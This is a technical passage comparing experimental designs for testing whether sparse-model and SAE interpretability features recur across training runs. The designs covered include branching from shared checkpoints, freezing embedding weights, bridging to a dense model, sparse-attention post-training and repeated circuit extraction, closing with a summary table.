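If runs diverge mainly at the start of training, researchers can have them share that early stage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this a forked-run experiment, in which several runs continue from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor, such as data order.

The design comes from work by Frankle and colleagues in 2020. According to *Model Merging* (2026), they trained two copies of a network from the same checkpoint with different random batches and measured the loss barrier between the results. For standard image classifiers, the barrier disappeared if the copies separated after a short period of shared training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats this with a 110-layer image classifier and finds that the shared period can be a small part of training. But even when the copies separate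 somewhat later, the curvature of the loss still rises between them, so copies with no loss barrier between them may still have settled in different regions.

It is useful to plot feature agreement against branching time, because a steep rise suggests that the features settle around that point. Runs that branch at time zero share only their initial weights. Runs that branch at the end of training are the same model, so their score is 1. The curve can fall in between if it is based on one starting run, but not if it uses an inner-product score averaged over several, because a later branch shares everything that an earlier one does and more.

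Language models may need a longer shared period than image classifiers. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of Pythia models with different seeds diverge sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, within the first 1.4% of training. Most gains in ability come later, between about steps 10,000 and 100,000. Branching at steps 0, 256, 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 would cover both periods.

In a weight-sparse transformer, the branching time also determines how much of their wiring the runs share. Gao and colleagues reduce the number of nonzero weights linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. On the shorter schedule, a model that will end with one in a thousand of its weights nonzero still has about 80% of them nonzero after a tenth of training, so runs that branch there choose most of their final connections independently. Runs that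 branch after the halfway point inherit a nearly finished pattern of connections, so high agreement between them is not surprising.

The loss barrier is a poor measure for these models. Averaging the weights of two sparse networks with different connections gives a network with up to twice as many connections, which exceeds the sparsity limit both were trained under. A barrier might appear only for that reason. Comparing features directly avoids this problem.

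More generally, a loss barrier is only indirect evidence about mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after reordering neurons. The conjecture does not imply that networks with such a path use the same mechanisms. Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with no barrier between them had measurably different representations.

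Branches can also agree because they see the same later data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) controls for this with pairs of networks that share the branching time and the data order after it, but not the early training. A feature study could use the same control. If those pairs agree as much as true branches do, the shared early training did not cause the branches' agreement.

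Branching is most informative when the runs separate early, but early separation saves little compute. Three branches use as much compute as 2.8 full training runs if they separate after a tenth of training, 2.0 if they separate halfway, and 1.2 if they separate after nine tenths, compared with 3 for fully separate runs. For ordinary models, PolyPythias checkpoints remove the need to train the shared part, although a faithful continuation also needs the optimiser's running averages, which a published checkpoint may lack.

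For a fair comparison, the ordinary models should branch at the same fraction of training, with new SAEs trained on every branch. This version of B then shares as much as the restricted version of A does.

### Freezing the input and output weights

Another option is to keep the weights that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions, and retrain everything else. McCann did this with the small bracket-tracking transformer. After training one model normally, McCann trained four more with its finished input and output weights frozen and the rest of each network trained from a new start. A second group of five models shared no weights.

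After the best alignment, the largest mismatch between weights was about 7.5 in the independent group and about 0.5 in the group with frozen weights. McCann attributes this to independent models differing both in the labels of their inputs and outputs and in the computation between them. Fixing the labels leaves only the difference in computation.

The fall in the mismatch score may overstate how much more alike the interiors became. The frozen matrices are identical in all five models, so if the score includes them, some of the improvement is automatic. A score of 0.5 is also still about 500 times the limit of 0.001 that McCann had set for calling two models the same. The models also differed in how they used their parts. When McCann used the first model to predict how much removing each part would matter in the aligned others, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at only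 0.52 to 0.69, compared with above 0.99 within one model.

The five models are not independent either, because four of them were trained with frozen input and output weights that had been fitted to the rest of the first model. Freezing random input and output weights instead would avoid favouring one run, but it could make every model worse.

Freezing the input weights of a weight-sparse transformer would make some features recur by construction. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, the input weights for an opening square bracket write to channels 759, 826 and 1711, which then act as bracket detectors. Every model retrained with those weights frozen would start with the same detectors in the same channels. A stability score should exclude such channels, or at least be reported separately for the first layer and later layers.

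Fixing one part can also change what the rest learns. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 with ten sets of initial weights and the same batches in the same order. When they fixed one dictionary direction along the dominant direction of the activations, the median number of live features fell from 2,864 to 1,879. The SAEs also left 17.4% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, up from 14.9%.

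Agreement between models with frozen input and output weights therefore measures how repeatable the interior is once the labels at both ends are fixed. It does not estimate A, and the inequality at the start of the section doesn't strictly apply to this design, because the frozen models follow a different training procedure. This agreement is the right quantity for a laboratory that plans to reuse its old input and output weights in each new model.

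### Linking several sparse models to one dense model

An SAE study holds a finished model fixed, and none of the designs so far does the same. The closest match trains several sparse models to stand in for one dense model, using Gao and colleagues' bridges.

A bridge sits before each attention and feed-forward block. Its encoder turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's with a linear map, followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder is a linear map back. The sparse model trains on ordinary text prediction together with three further goals:

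- Each bridge should predict one model's activations accurately from the other's.
- If the dense model's activations enter the sparse model partway through, the sparse model should finish with the dense model's predictions.
- If the sparse model's activations enter the dense model, the dense model should still make nearly the same predictions.

Gao and colleagues tested the link between the sparse and dense models by changing a channel in the sparse model and transferring the change to the dense one. When they changed the channel for quotation mark type, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

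They point out that each bridge can be viewed as an SAE whose features are the sparse model's channels. This makes the comparison with W unusually direct, because every decoder writes into the activation space of the same dense model and the cosine similarity between decoder directions is meaningful without rotation. One can train ordinary SAEs at the same place in the dense model, with as many features as the sparse model has channels, and apply the same score to both. The score should ignore signs, since a channel can be positive or negative.

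A pilot might not need new training. Gao and colleagues used two different four-layer sparse models linked to the same dense model for their two tests, and they released the weights of the sparse models in their experiments. These two models may differ in more than their seeds, so their agreement would be a rough first estimate of seed stability.

An SAE still has to reconstruct activations at only one layer, while a linked sparse model also has to predict text and pass usable activations to its own next layer. These extra requirements could raise agreement between seeds by leaving fewer good solutions, or lower it by making training harder. Reports should therefore give the reconstruction error of the bridges and the SAEs side by side.

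High agreement would mean that weight-sparse training gives a repeatable account of that dense model. But the bridges pull every copy towards the same activations, so weight-sparse models trained alone might not converge. The design also takes substantial compute, because each new seed requires training another sparse model.

### Making a trained model's attention sparse

A conversion that takes less compute changes the trained model directly. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to every attention connection between two tokens, and a closed gate blocks the connection. The gate for tokens $i$ and $j$ is open with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors that attention already uses to compare tokens and $\sigma$ maps their dot product to a value between 0 and 1.

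Training then reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and falls when it is above. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections while its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44% while its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits for simple tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections.

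Someone could repeat this conversion with different random gates and data orders. The loss target helps by making the converted models equally good at prediction, which is hard to arrange when training from scratch.

But most of what the conversions share would come from their common parent. The method makes attention sparse and leaves the neurons as dense as before, so two converted models will probably have similar neurons even if the conversion is erratic. The study should therefore also compare each converted model with the parent. If two conversions of GPT-2 agree at 0.95 and each agrees with the original at 0.96, nearly all of the agreement between them could be inherited.

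A better score would compare which connections the two conversions keep open on the same text, since this is what the conversion decides. One can compare heads by position because, for example, head 5 in layer 3 of both conversions comes from the same head of the parent. Sheng and Fu could not safely do this with independently trained models. Two random selections of 0.22% of connections would have a Jaccard index of only about 0.001, but that baseline is too easy to beat because attention often favours nearby tokens. A fairer baseline would shuffle connections only among pairs of tokens the same distance apart.

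A shared parent doesn't guarantee agreement. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 146 SAE features passed a strict test for a change, yet the strongest of them ranked first in only one of five seeded runs. Kwok and colleagues found that trained networks are far less sensitive to perturbation than new ones, but that longer pretraining sometimes made later fine-tuning less stable. On two language tasks, the fully trained BERT checkpoint had higher barriers than much earlier checkpoints, and fine-tuning OLMo on mathematics problems showed a similar trend. A conversion study's result may therefore depend on how long the parent was trained, so one parent is not enough for a general claim.

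### Repeating only the extraction

The last step keeps the interpretable model fixed and repeats only the search for a circuit. This design makes sense only if the search is partly random.

A new seed may change Gao and colleagues' pruning less than it seems to. Each neuron or channel has a mask value and stays in the circuit while that value is positive. In their suggested settings, the masks start at about 0.1 with random noise of about 0.01, so practically every neuron and channel starts in the circuit in every run. The noise mainly affects which ones drop out first. New batches of task examples also add variation.

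Tuning is a third thing that can be held fixed or repeated. The 256 pruning jobs for each model and task use different settings, and Gao and colleagues report poor results in the early rounds and much better ones near the end. Reusing the final settings with a new seed repeats only one job. Rerunning the whole search repeats everything that another laboratory would have to do, and may produce a different circuit because the search settled on other settings. Rerunning the search better matches an SAE study in which each run includes its own tuning, and reusing the final settings better matches one that keeps its settings fixed.

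Repeated extraction is most useful for correcting the results of designs that retrain the model. If two circuits extracted from the same model have an agreement of only 0.6, then an agreement of 0.5 between circuits from two retrained models does not indicate that the models differ much.

### What each design permits

A "run" in the table is one complete training of an interpretable model.

| Design | Fixed | Varies | Cost | Permitted conclusion |
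|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | Architecture, text and settings | Initial weights and data order | One run per model | How well features survive retraining (A), for comparison with B |
| Shared data order | Data order | Initial weights | One run per model | Upper estimate of A; can rule out a lead over B |
| Shared initial weights | Initial weights | Data order | One run per model | Upper estimate of A; can rule out a lead over B |
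| Complete repeat | Initial weights and data order | GPU rounding | One run per model | Whether fixing the seed keeps features together at all |
| Branching | Everything up to a checkpoint | Later data order | Slightly less than full runs for early branches, far less for late ones | When features become settled; upper estimate of A |
| Frozen input and output weights | Weights at both ends, taken from one model | Interior weights and data order | Nearly one run per model | How repeatable the interior is once the labels are fixed |
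| Bridges to one dense model | Finished dense model | Sparse model, bridges and data order | One sparse run per seed, plus the bridges | How repeatable a sparse account of that model is, for comparison with W |
| Sparse-attention post-training | Starting weights | Random gates and data order | One fine-tuning per seed | How repeatable the conversion is, after allowing for inheritance |
| Repeated extraction | Finished interpretable model | Starting masks, task batches and possibly tuning | From one pruning job to a full search of 256 | How repeatable the circuit is, for comparison with W |
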